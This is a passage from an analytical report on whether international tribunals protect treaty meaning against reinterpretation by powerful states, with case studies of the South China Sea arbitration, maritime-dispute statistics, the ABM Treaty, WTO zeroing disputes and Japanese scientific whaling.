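The arbitrators issued a unanimous award on 12 July 2016. According to the summary in Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*, they found that China's claim to historic rights over resources was incompatible with the way UNCLOS divides the sea. These waters had been high seas before the convention, so Chinese fishermen had been using a freedom that everyone shared, and their fishing could not give China a special right.

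The arbitrators also found that no feature in the Spratlys had an exclusive economic zone. Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, and Second Thomas Shoal were therefore in the Philippine zone, according to SunStar's *14 nations mark 10 years of SCS ruling, reject China's sweeping claims* (2026). They found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration, according to The Independent News' *Philippines marks 10 years since South China Sea ruling* (2026).

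In its award, the tribunal did not decide who owned any land or draw any boundary, a limit that the American Society of International Law stressed in its summary. China can therefore keep claiming every island in the Spratlys without contradicting the award, as long as it does not claim more water around them than UNCLOS permits. The tribunal also did not rule on the military standoff at Second Thomas Shoal.

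### The argument over rocks and islands

Article 121(3) denies an exclusive economic zone to rocks that "cannot sustain human habitation or economic life of their own". A small rock with only a 12-mile territorial sea gives its owner rights over about 1,550 square kilometres of water and seabed. A 200-mile exclusive economic zone around the same rock would cover about 431,000 square kilometres if it did not overlap another state's zone.

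The drafters never defined the phrase, and no international court had explained it in detail before 2016. The arbitrators asked whether a feature, in its natural condition, could support a stable community of people, or economic activity that neither depended on outside supplies nor merely extracted local resources. Even Itu Aba, the largest natural feature in the Spratlys, failed the test. It has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison, but the arbitrators did not count people who depended on outside supplies. They regarded earlier fishermen and guano miners as temporary visitors.

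Critics say the tribunal invented this test. They point out that the article does not mention a stable community and that many states claim large zones around tiny or uninhabited islands. Japan claims one around Okinotori, two small outcrops in the Philippine Sea, and the United States and France claim them around remote Pacific islands. The Chinese foreign ministry made the same argument in its 2026 statement when it asked whether the countries that support the award have given up their own claims of this kind.

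Defenders of the award reply that the Vienna Convention requires agreement among all the parties, which the practice of some states cannot show. Britain, for example, gave up the wide fishing zone around Rockall, an Atlantic outcrop, when it joined UNCLOS in 1997. China itself invoked Article 121(3) against Japan's claim around Okinotori in 2009. The strict test also serves the article's purpose of stopping states from using tiny rocks to close off huge areas of sea.

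The reply shows that state practice had not settled the question against the tribunal, but not that the states of 1982 had agreed on this particular test. They probably had not agreed on any. The tribunal rejected one new reading, China's historic rights, but had to provide another itself, and some of the award's strongest supporters could lose a lot of sea if they applied that second reading to their own claims.

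### How other governments responded

Many governments supported arbitration in principle more readily than they supported the result. Before the ruling, 41 countries had called on both sides to respect it, according to the *Arbitration Support Tracker* of the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of a Washington research institute. One month after the ruling, AMTI found only seven governments calling for compliance, while 33 others had made positive but weaker statements. The European Union's members had backed binding arbitration in March 2016 but did not describe the award as binding when it came out.

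Support for China's position also shrank. Before the ruling, China claimed that more than 60 countries agreed that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) could find public confirmation from 31, and only six governments rejected the award in the first month after the ruling.

For six years, Britain and Germany were the only governments to move from general approval to calling for compliance with the award. From November 2022, 18 more did so, including France, Italy, India and South Korea. AMTI connects this to the war in Ukraine, which made governments more worried about international rules, and to a more active Philippine policy. By January 2025 it counted 27 governments calling for compliance and eight rejecting the award. An earlier count in GMA News listed the eight as China, Montenegro, Pakistan, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Taiwan and Vanuatu. The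 ruling on islands directly affects Taiwan, which holds Itu Aba.

On the award's tenth anniversary in July 2026, 14 governments called it "final, legally binding, and definitive" between China and the Philippines in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on the 10th anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026). They included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia, which AMTI had not listed among the governments that changed position. The European Union (2026) said both parties must respect the award and fully implement it. If each EU member counts separately, at least 37 governments have now called the award binding or said the parties must comply with it. The 14 governments expressly endorsed the ruling against historic rights but did not mention the test for islands.

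Most countries have taken no position, and AMTI found in January 2025 that none of the Philippines' Southeast Asian neighbours had formally endorsed the award. But some of them use its reasoning. In December 2019 Malaysia claimed an area of seabed beyond its 200-mile zone, starting a long exchange of diplomatic notes at the UN. By September 2020, 12 countries had joined in, and AMTI's *Who's Taking Sides on China's Maritime Claims* (2020) reports that nearly all the states that took a public position that year disputed some part of China's claims.

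Indonesia said the award had confirmed its own view, without explicitly telling China to comply. Vietnam wrote that the size of the waters around each disputed feature depended on Article 121(3). France, Germany and Britain said that building up a reef could not change its legal status. These governments could dispute China's legal claims without joining the Philippines' demand that China obey the tribunal.

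### What China and Russia did after losing

China has continued to act on its claims. In 2024 its ships fired water cannon at a Philippine coast guard vessel near Scarborough Shoal, as a photograph in The Irish Times (2026) shows. Rubio (2025), the American secretary of state, wrote in *On The 9th Anniversary Of The Philippines-China South China Sea Arbitral Tribunal* that China had ignored the tribunal's award and become more aggressive. In July 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry described its measures as "reasonable, legitimate, professional and restrained" and called the award null and void.

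In October 2016 China let Filipino fishermen return to waters near Scarborough Shoal, which the arbitrators had said it could not close to them. But it did so after Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines shortly before the ruling, set the ruling aside and sought better relations with Beijing. The ruling may have given him something to bargain with, although better relations alone could explain the concession. Chinese ships later restricted access again.

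China kept making its legal arguments after it lost the case. In 2026 its foreign ministry still claimed historic rights, along with an exclusive economic zone based on whole groups of South China Sea islands. The ministry put the second claim in UNCLOS terms, but it conflicts with the tribunal's view that states cannot claim a zone for the Spratlys as a group when the individual features have none.

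Russia has reacted differently to losing cases. In September 2013 its forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, after a protest at an oil platform in Russia's exclusive economic zone. Russia denied that the sea tribunal had jurisdiction and did not appear, and in November the tribunal ordered it to release the ship and crew. Russia freed the crew under a domestic amnesty and returned the ship in 2014. In 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million to settle the dispute, about half of what arbitrators had awarded.

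Russia also did not attend the 2019 hearing on the captured Ukrainian vessels. It ignored the order to release them and their crews immediately, but it returned the sailors in a prisoner exchange that September and the ships in November. In both cases it eventually did much of what the judges had ordered but refused to say the law required it.

These cases fit the sceptics' prediction that a strong state will comply when it has to give up little. Russia gave up a protest ship, some captured vessels and a modest sum, whereas complying with the 2016 award would require China to give up resource claims across a large part of the South China Sea. Russia also had more than one reason to act, since the amnesty covered many other prisoners and the exchange with Ukraine brought some of its own people home.

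### Scoring China's record

Of the three outcomes that could count as protection, the award did most for legal meaning and least for conduct.

| Disputed question | Legal meaning | Acceptance by other states | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military activity in the zone | Unsettled when China joined and still unsettled | Divided, with no clear trend | More forceful near home, freer abroad |
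| Historic rights | Firm after a unanimous ruling against China | Growing support for the ruling, mostly since 2022 | No lasting retreat |
| Rocks and islands | Clearer, but through a new and strict test | Support in this dispute, with contrary claims elsewhere | Still claims a zone from the Spratlys |

The dispute over historic rights is the best evidence that a tribunal can protect the meaning of a rule. China became much stronger after 1998, but its reading of those rights did not become the accepted one. The tribunal's award gave distant governments a specific legal conclusion they could endorse without having to form their own view of every reef. They have no ruling to endorse on military activity, and the old disagreement over it continues.

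The comparison isn't a fair test of courts, though, because China's claim to historic rights was weaker from the start. Several neighbours stood to lose fish and oil from it and would have objected even without a tribunal. On military activity, both sides had a serious argument, and some of China's neighbours agreed with China. The award against historic rights may therefore have strengthened a rejection that would have happened anyway.

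The Philippines could not have brought its case if China had not been a member of UNCLOS. Under customary law alone, the Philippines could have protested and gathered supporters, but it would not have had a binding judgment. The judgment did not make China leave the disputed waters.

### What else could explain China's conduct

China's growing power explains how it could send ships far from its coast, but it doesn't explain the timing of that decision as well. The economy grew by about 10 percent a year through the 1980s and 1990s, and the navy turned towards more distant waters in 1985. Chubb argues that if power alone had driven the policy, China should have started building its large patrol fleets years earlier. The government approved those fleets only after ratifying UNCLOS, and it set out the patrol agency's duties in the same month it adopted the 1998 law.

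China's energy needs also help explain its campaign against Vietnam's foreign partners. China became a net energy importer in 1993, and the value of its energy imports tripled between 2004 and 2006. However, it had known about the offshore fields for years and had tolerated much of the earlier work there.

Nationalism may have made concessions harder, especially over land that the government says has been Chinese since ancient times. But the changes in Chinese policy in 2007 and 2008 concerned the waters and resources around disputed islands. None involved taking control of the islands themselves, where nationalist feeling would probably be strongest. Chinese officials also complained for years that the public cared too little about the sea, and used UNCLOS in campaigns to make people care more.

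Chubb argues that UNCLOS shaped what China wanted. In 1996 a Chinese agency welcomed the convention as giving the country about 3 million square kilometres of waters to manage, some of which neighbours also claimed. In the two decades after ratification, Chinese authorities issued 156 laws, regulations and other measures on the exclusive economic zone alone. These measures gave officials both a reason to ask for ships and the domestic legal authority to use them. China accepted the treaty's new rights but rejected the limits that came with them.

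This account fits the order of events well, but it relies heavily on documents from agencies that benefited from the policy. Agencies seeking money for patrol ships had reason to cite any law that supported their requests, so the documents may exaggerate how much the law mattered. China had also acted forcefully before it ratified UNCLOS, as when it occupied Mischief Reef in early 1995. Chubb accepts that UNCLOS was only one cause and that coastal states might have claimed 200-mile zones anyway. He suggests that without UNCLOS, China would have developed its claims more slowly and the dashed line might have remained a claim to islands.

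If he is even partly right, the treaty helped create the assertive state that its dispute system later had to restrain. Some of the trouble may also have come from gaps in the text. States had to collect geological data to support claims to seabed beyond 200 nautical miles, and many faced a May 2009 deadline. But UNCLOS gave coastal states control over marine research in their zones, so China treated Vietnam's surveys in disputed waters as violations and sent ships to disrupt them.

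Chinese officials also believed that a state could strengthen its claim to disputed waters by patrolling them. Under Article 77, a coastal state's rights over its continental shelf do not depend on occupation, so patrols cannot strengthen a claim there. The articles on the exclusive economic zone have no equivalent sentence. Chubb thinks adding one might have made states less anxious to patrol the waters they dispute.

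## What statistical studies of maritime disputes found

To look beyond single cases such as China's, political scientists have pooled many maritime disputes and compared states that joined UNCLOS, or chose one of its courts, with states that did not. They find that members have maritime disputes less often, and that states that chose a court negotiate more. These findings are weaker evidence about reinterpretation than they first appear, mainly because of what the researchers counted.

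### The maritime claims data

Most of this work uses a list from the Issue Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of what states quarrel over. Its researchers search newspapers, histories, journal articles and government documents for diplomatic conflicts between pairs of states whose maritime zones could overlap. Each "maritime claim" on the list has a challenger and a target, which is the state that controls the disputed area or resource at the time. Claims can be about boundaries, fish, navigation or the legal basis of a state's rights, such as whether a feature is a rock or an island.

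The figures come mainly from Mitchell and Owsiak's *Judicialization of the Sea*, a 2020 working paper that became a journal article in 2021. It uses the part of the list that covers the Western Hemisphere and Europe from 1900 to 2001. That part contains 143 claims, 115 of which began in or after 1945. It also contains 90 related militarised disputes, in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. The list includes the dispute between the United States and Canada over the Gulf of Maine and Britain's dispute with Iceland over fishing.

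Worldwide, the project has identified 270 maritime claims and 935 attempts to settle them peacefully. States turned to arbitrators or judges in only 29 of the 270. Most disputes never reach a court, so courts can affect them only through what governments expect a court to do.

### Membership and declared zones

In *Ruling the Sea*, Nemeth, Mitchell and colleagues (2014) compared two changes in the law, UNCLOS membership and the declaration of an exclusive economic zone, across the same regions and years. A state can declare a zone without joining the treaty, as the United States did in 1983.

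Pairs of UNCLOS members started fewer new claims and took more of their disputes to third parties, such as mediators or courts. Declared maritime zones were associated with more agreements negotiated directly between the two states. Neither membership nor declared zones were associated with less militarised conflict.

This is about as close as the statistical work comes to comparing a treaty with custom, since a state outside UNCLOS has to base its zone on custom. On these results, custom worked fairly well, because states with declared zones reached agreements without a tribunal. But many states both joined the treaty and declared a zone, so the two effects are hard to separate. The treaty was also in force for only the last seven of the 102 years studied.

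### Bargaining under the threat of a lawsuit

The theory behind the later work comes from family law. In a 1979 article on divorce, Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that couples who settle privately still bargain based on what a judge would probably give each of them. Mitchell and Owsiak apply this to states, arguing that a court both sides have accepted makes the threat of a lawsuit more credible and that its past judgments help both sides predict the result.

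Suppose Norland and a neighbour dispute a fishing ground worth 100, and a lawsuit would cost each of them 10. If both expect judges to award the neighbour 60, the neighbour will accept anything above 50 and Norland will offer anything below 70, so they can settle. If the neighbour expects to get 80 and Norland expects it to get only 40, they cannot settle, because the neighbour will demand at least 70 and Norland will offer at most 50. A court with a clear record can bring their expectations closer together.

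By the same arithmetic, a strong state can gain from a settlement. If a lawsuit would cost the neighbour 30 and Norland only 5, the neighbour will accept anything above 30. Norland might then settle for 35, a little over half of what the judges would have awarded. Cases at the International Court of Justice also take about four years on average, which a rich government can usually bear more easily than a poor one. A researcher would record a peaceful settlement, even though the neighbour had given up much of what the rule entitled it to.

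Michael Gilligan, Leslie Johns and Peter Rosendorff argued in 2010 that a strong court can make states less willing to negotiate or reveal information before trial. Mitchell and Owsiak answer that judgments clear up ambiguities in UNCLOS, which helps even states that never go to court.

That answer depends on judges being reasonably consistent. Squatrito, in *International Judicial Performance and the Law of the Sea*, objects that the theory treats judges' performance as more or less irrelevant. The rocks and islands dispute supports her objection, because governments negotiating over a small island before the 2016 award had little basis for predicting how judges would rule.

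The theory also assumes that the loser will probably comply. Mitchell and Owsiak cite high compliance with the International Court of Justice and assume that states expect the same of other tribunals, but they knew of no compliance figures for the sea tribunal or for arbitrations at the Permanent Court of Arbitration. A state that plans to ignore a ruling against it, as China ignored one in 2016, has less reason to settle beforehand. An average across all states could therefore overstate how much a lawsuit threatens the strongest ones.

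### What choosing a court went with

Mitchell and Owsiak test the theory on about 126,000 *dyad-years*, each being one pair of states in one year, such as the United States and Canada in 1970. Of these, 32,944 qualify only because one state was a major power. The sample has 143 new claims, or roughly one per 880 dyad-years, so even a large percentage change in the risk of a claim is a small change in the number of claims.

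The studies compare pairs of states by whether they had signed UNCLOS, ratified it and filed declarations under Article 287 naming the forums they accept. States that filed these declarations had fewer maritime claims, negotiated peacefully more often and had less need for judges to settle their disputes. This fits the theory, which predicts that states will seldom use a court they have accepted.

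Alter, in *Introduction to the Symposium on Sara McLaughlin Mitchell & Andrew P. Owsiak*, praises the study for separating the effect of written rules from the effect of courts. UNCLOS replaced several vague rules with specific distances, which could reduce disputes even without a court. But the study does not compare states that face a tribunal with states that face none, because a party that files no declaration is still subject to compulsory arbitration, which is how the Philippines could sue China. The comparison therefore mostly measures the added effect of choosing a court in advance. Compulsory arbitration might still matter a great deal even if that choice made no difference.

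The results also vary by forum. Joint acceptance of ordinary arbitration was associated with fewer claims in some models and more in others. Joint acceptance of the International Court of Justice had a weaker effect in most of the models of peaceful settlement.

Signing UNCLOS was more strongly associated with changes in states' behaviour than ratifying it was, and Mitchell and Owsiak conclude that the treaty changed how most states handled disputes before it became binding. These less prominent results count against the American argument that accession provides the protection, because a signature alone gives a state no right to sue. They fit better with the idea that a widely accepted text influences governments whether or not they are parties. But the data cover so few years after the treaty came into force that the effect of ratification may not have had time to show.

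They also tested opt-out declarations under Article 298 and found no effect on either the peaceful or the militarised handling of claims. If judges provide most of the protection, opting out should weaken it. But the result is weak evidence that opt-outs are harmless, because the data end in 2001, five years before China filed its declaration, and there were few UNCLOS cases before then to deter states.

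### Treaty or custom?

An anonymous reviewer of the article objected that the apparent effects of UNCLOS could be effects of customary law, since states were already discussing exclusive economic zones in the 1970s and much of the treaty reflects custom. This problem matters even more for the question in this report than it did for the article.

Mitchell and Owsiak reply that states did not fully agree on the zones until UNCLOS, but concede that it may be impossible to separate the treaty from custom. They also argue that the effects grew over time, which suggests that writing the rules into a treaty added something. When they split the data by period, Article 287 declarations were more strongly associated with bilateral negotiation in 1994–2001 than in 1982–1993. The theory of litigation threats predicts this, because nobody could sue under UNCLOS until it came into force in 1994.

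However, both periods are short, and few pairs of states had a maritime claim between them and had both filed declarations. Other models that allowed the effects to change over time showed no such change. Mitchell and Owsiak say elsewhere in the article that they hesitate to draw strong conclusions from the split, so it gives only weak support to their reply to the reviewer.

Counting disputes may also make treaty rules look more stable than customary ones. States defend a customary rule partly by protesting, and a formal protest can appear in the data as a diplomatic conflict. A customary rule could appear to cause more disputes than an equally stable treaty rule because its defenders had to keep objecting.

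### Boundaries and quiet settlements

Áslaug Ásgeirsdóttir and Martin Steinwand's *Dispute Settlement Mechanisms and Maritime Boundary Settlements* (2015) studies how dispute procedures relate to a different outcome, whether neighbours settle their sea boundaries. An advantage of studying boundaries is that geography largely determines which states need one, so researchers can include neighbours that never quarrelled publicly as well as those that did.

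But a settled boundary doesn't show that a rule kept its meaning. UNCLOS leaves boundaries mainly to agreement between the neighbours, who can accept almost any line. One state may give up water in return for a share of a gas field, or because its neighbour is much stronger. In a 2018 article, Ásgeirsdóttir and Steinwand studied how states divide contested waters. The division is a better guide to whether power changes the outcome than the fact of settlement, although an unequal division can still be lawful.

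Counting judgments and agreements can also miss the effect of a treaty's procedures, as in the boundary dispute between Australia and Timor-Leste. Australia had excluded boundary disputes from compulsory jurisdiction, so Timor-Leste could not obtain a binding ruling. It instead began conciliation, which did not require Australia's consent, and the two governments agreed on a boundary in 2018. According to Mitchell and Owsiak, no other state had used that procedure when their article appeared. A count would record an agreement and no judgment, although Timor-Leste might not have got the agreement without the treaty's procedures.

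Ásgeirsdóttir (2021) warns in *Explaining State Adjudication Choices* about the limits of focusing on visible processes. Much of what a court achieves could be invisible. If Norland's lawyers told their minister that a new definition of "catch" would lose in court, and the minister dropped the idea, there would probably be no record of it in newspapers or diplomatic archives.

### Which states accept courts

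States that are already content with the rules may be the most likely to accept a court's jurisdiction. A small example shows how much this could distort the results.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of states and the court has no effect on disputes. In 40 pairs, both governments are content with the existing rules, and the chance of a new dispute within ten years is 5 percent. In the other 60, at least one government wants the rules to change, and the chance is 30 percent. Thirty of the content pairs accept the court's jurisdiction, but only 10 of the discontented pairs do.

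| Pairs of states | Accept the court | Expected disputes | Do not accept it | Expected disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the rules | 30 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Discontented | 10 | 3 | 50 | 15 |
| All | 40 | 4.5 (11%) | 60 | 15.5 (26%) |

Pairs of countries that accept the court have less than half the dispute rate of other pairs, although the court prevented no disputes. A researcher who knew which governments were content could compare equally content pairs and see that their dispute rates were the same whether or not they accepted the court. But governments don't publish how content they are, and their diplomats may have good reasons to hide it.

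Mitchell and Owsiak partly address this problem by controlling for military capabilities and for how long a pair of states has gone without a militarised dispute, among other factors. A long peace reasonably suggests that two states get along, but it may also mean that one was too weak to challenge the other, which is the case that matters for a rising state.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A weak state that expects trouble from a powerful neighbour has more reason to want a court than a state with friendly neighbours does. If many such states accept courts, a simple comparison will make courts look less effective than they are.

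There is some evidence that contented states aren't the only ones that accept courts. Sara McLaughlin Mitchell and Emilia Powell found in 2011 that pairs of states accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction were more likely than other pairs to have militarised disputes, but also more likely to reach agreements and comply with them. States in the Western Hemisphere drove the finding on disputes, while in Europe such pairs had a lower risk of conflict. If only contented states accepted courts, these pairs should have had fewer militarised disputes in both regions. This suggests that selection varies by region, so simply lowering every estimate would not correct for it.

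Comparing the same pair of states before and after both accept a court would control for lasting differences between pairs. It would not rule out the possibility that the two governments accepted the court because their relations had already improved.

### What a count of disputes leaves out

The larger problem, which would remain even if states accepted courts at random, is that a maritime claim enters the data only when one state challenges another. Suppose Norland announces that only landed fish count as catch. If all 11 of its neighbours protest, a researcher may record 11 disputes. If none of them protests, the researcher records no dispute, even though Norland's reading may become the accepted one and displace the original rule.

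A fall in the number of claims could therefore mean that states have kept to the old rule or that they have accepted a new one. The number of settlements is also ambiguous, because a settlement may follow the rule, adjust it or just divide the resource. Militarised disputes are a better indicator of how a strong state behaves, and the 2014 study found no benefit from membership on that measure.

The 143 claims from the Western Hemisphere and Europe are also only a little over half of the 270 in the worldwide list, and they leave out the South China Sea. Many of the European states were allies or were joining the same economic institutions. This may have made their disputes easier to settle, but it would not apply between China and its neighbours.

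In 2017, Kelly Daniels and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell used data with wider geographic coverage and also found that pairs of UNCLOS parties were less likely to start a new maritime dispute, so the result on membership does not depend entirely on the two original regions. New disputes were more likely between powerful, economically advanced and democratic states, and between states that had fought before. These results show that strong states have more maritime disputes than weak ones, but not what happens when a weak state becomes strong. For example, Britain and China could count as equally strong in a year when their fleets were similar, even though only Britain had a strong navy when states negotiated UNCLOS.

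Krisch and colleagues come closer to measuring the right outcome, since they trace changes in the law itself. But their cases span so many fields that few differ only in whether a tribunal could hear them.

### A study that would test the question

A direct test would track how each government interprets a rule over time. Researchers could begin with five disputed subjects in the law of the sea: warships in the territorial sea, foreign military activity in the exclusive economic zone, passage through straits, historic rights, and rocks and islands. They could collect what governments have said about each since 1982 in laws, declarations, diplomatic notes and UN debates. Coders who did not know the country or date would then judge whether two statements give the rule the same meaning.

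The study would need separate records of how other states responded and what the government's ships did. It would also need a measure of how much a country's maritime capability had grown, such as the change in its naval and coast guard tonnage since it joined the treaty. The existing claims data would help, because they already include disputes about the legal basis of maritime rights.

The hardest part would be measuring a state's exposure to tribunals, which varies by subject and depends on its opponents' opt-out declarations as well as its own. For each government, subject and year, researchers could calculate the share of affected states that were able to bring a case. The rising state controls only part of that share, which reduces the selection problem. If tribunals protect treaty rules from reinterpretation, governments should reinterpret them less often on subjects where more of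 their opponents could sue.

Even a well-designed study of this kind would have few cases. Suppose it followed six rising states on all five subjects, making 30 combinations, and half of these were open to a lawsuit. If governments changed their reading in three of the 15 combinations open to a lawsuit and six of the other 15, the rate would be twice as high without a tribunal. But if tribunals made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still appear by chance about 43 percent of the time. The uncertainty would be greater still because one government's readings of five related rules are not independent. To get enough cases, researchers would have to add rising states and disputed rules from other treaties.

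## What happened to rules in arms control, trade and whaling

Disputes over missile defence, import duties and whaling add a few of the missing cases, and the treaties involved had different ways of settling them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had only a commission on which both parties sat. The WTO had judges whose rulings took effect almost automatically. The whaling convention had no court of its own, but Australia was still able to take Japan to an international court.

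### Testing lasers under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. Each feared that a nationwide missile defence would push the other side to build more missiles, or tempt the side that had it to strike first. The treaty allowed each side two small defensive sites, a limit they reduced to one in 1974. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

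In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences that might include lasers in space. American officials had told Congress that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the country to study such weapons in a laboratory but not to test them in orbit. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for this "broad interpretation".

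Sofaer relied on two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An agreed statement attached to the treaty adds that if systems "based on other physical principles" appear, the parties will discuss specific limits on them. Sofaer argued that the ban in Article V covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, because the parties would have had no reason to promise to discuss limits on space lasers if the ban already covered them.

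Defenders of the narrow interpretation replied that the treaty defined a system by what it was for, and that "currently" introduced a description of the technology of the day. Under this reading the agreed statement still had a purpose, because Article V doesn't cover fixed, land-based systems. A party could develop and test a fixed laser on land, but the statement stopped it from deploying that laser without a further agreement. The words can support either reading, but the narrow one fits the treaty's purpose much better, because a ban on national defences would have been worth little if it lapsed as soon as engineers replaced a radar with another kind of sensor.

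The Soviet Union rejected the new, broad interpretation, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. American allies in Europe complained. On 14 October, eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. The administration considered the broad interpretation legally justified but would keep the programme within the narrow one.

The treaty's body, the Standing Consultative Commission, could not have settled the argument. Its American and Soviet members met in private and could act only when both governments agreed. This worked for some technical questions, but not when one side had a strong reason to refuse. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. Soviet officials insisted for years that the radar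 was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty exempted. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation, more because of political change in Moscow than because of the commission.

### The Senate as a substitute tribunal

The U.S. Senate resisted the broad interpretation most effectively. Sam Nunn, who became chairman of its Armed Services Committee in 1987, examined the 1972 hearings, the later conduct of both governments and the secret negotiating record. In March 1987 he told the Senate that, on balance, all of this supported the narrow interpretation. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had complained in 1972 that it would ban laser weapons in space.

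Nunn consulted much the same materials as a judge would under the Vienna Convention, but he gave more weight to what American officials had told senators. Those statements are weak evidence of what the Soviet Union had agreed to. They were central for the Senate because senators had consented to the treaty as the administration explained it to them.

Congress could also enforce its view, which most international tribunals cannot do. In late 1987 it restricted the programme's money to tests compatible with the narrow interpretation. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition that presidents must interpret the treaty as the executive had explained it to the Senate. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

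A legislature with its own records, lawyers and budget can therefore do much of what a tribunal does. But Nunn became chairman only because the Democrats had won the Senate in the 1986 elections, and the Soviet Union had no comparable legislature to question its account of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Reagan administration also gave up little, because space lasers were nowhere near ready for the tests that the narrow interpretation banned. The gain from reinterpreting, *B* in the pricing model, was therefore small.

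The United States had more to gain by 2001, when President George W. Bush wanted a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea. Instead of reviving the broad interpretation, he gave the required six months' notice in December, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a federal judge dismissed the case. American institutions had preserved the treaty's meaning for 16 years, but they did not prevent the withdrawal.

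### Trade judges and the charge of inventing obligations

Under the GATT, a losing government could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended this when it opened in 1995. A panel hears the case, either side can appeal on points of law to the seven-member Appellate Body, and the ruling takes effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. No tribunal under UNCLOS has comparable power.

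The United States won many cases but lost repeatedly over a method called *zeroing*. A country may impose an extra duty on goods that a foreign firm "dumps", meaning it exports them for less than it charges at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $90 and one at $110. On average it has not dumped. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero, so it finds $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, or 5 percent.

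The WTO's anti-dumping agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices but does not mention zeroing, the practice of ignoring sales that would lower the dumping figure. American officials say that countries opposed to zeroing tried and failed to get a ban into the text. The agreement also requires panels to accept a national authority's reading where the text permits more than one. But the Appellate Body reasoned that dumping has to be measured for a product as a whole, so an authority cannot leave those sales out. It ruled against the European Communities' use of zeroing in 2001 and later against the American use in a series of cases.

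The judges did change American conduct. The Commerce Department stopped most zeroing in new investigations in 2007 and in periodic reviews in 2012. But American officials accused the judges of reinterpreting the treaty themselves. Congress had complained in a 2002 trade law that rulings were imposing new obligations, and the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative detailed the accusation in February 2020.

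The WTO's rule that judges may not add to or diminish members' obligations could not settle this argument. Banning zeroing adds an obligation if "fair comparison" permits zeroing, but allowing it takes a right away from exporters if the phrase excludes it. Judges therefore have to interpret the phrase before they can apply the rule, and the negotiators had apparently left it vague because they disagreed.

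A second complaint concerned China, which joined the WTO in 2001 and then grew rapidly. WTO rules let members impose duties to offset subsidies from a government or a "public body". The United States treated majority state-owned Chinese firms as public bodies. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that ownership was not enough, and that a firm had to possess or exercise governmental authority. American officials said this would let China subsidise its exporters through state companies. China, which had become more capable since joining, did not have to challenge the tribunal's reading of the rules because that reading suited it.

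### How the Appellate Body lost its members

Every WTO member must agree to appointments to the Appellate Body. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean on the body, because it objected to rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments. Three of the body's members have to hear each appeal, but from 11 December 2019 only one was left, and her term ended in November 2020.

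Other governments tried to meet the American objections. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have restated the limits on the judges' powers. The United States answered that the limits were already in the treaty text, and that repeating them would achieve nothing until members understood why the judges had disregarded them.

WTO panels can still hear complaints, but a government that loses can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitrators instead. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States has stayed out. In 2022 trade ministers promised to have a fully working dispute system by 2024. They missed that date, and the Appellate Body appears to have remained without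 members in 2026.

The GATT's national security exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies, and Russia argued the same after Ukraine challenged its restrictions on goods in transit. In April 2019 a panel rejected this view, holding that a government has wide discretion over what its security requires but that judges can decide whether an emergency exists. The panel relied partly on evidence from the 1940s negotiations, in which American officials had themselves worried that countries would use the exception to disguise commercial protection.

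Russia won that case because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. The United States lost in December 2022, when panels rejected its security defence of its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. It denied that the panels could review that defence, appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, and later raised the tariffs to 50 percent. The panels' account of what governments had originally agreed was fairly convincing, but it did not change American policy.

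### Scientific permits to hunt whales

The 1946 whaling convention set up the International Whaling Commission, whose members can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote. In 1982 they voted to reduce commercial catches to zero from the mid-1980s. A member can exempt itself from a new limit by objecting in time, as Norway did. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds.

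Article VIII of the convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan had made little use of these permits before the ban, but afterwards it used them for annual hunts in the Antarctic. The second Antarctic programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to take about 850 minke whales a year, along with smaller numbers of fin and humpback whales. The meat went on sale in Japan, which the convention allows, since it requires permit holders to process the whales they kill. Australia and other opponents said that Japan was continuing commercial whaling and calling it research.

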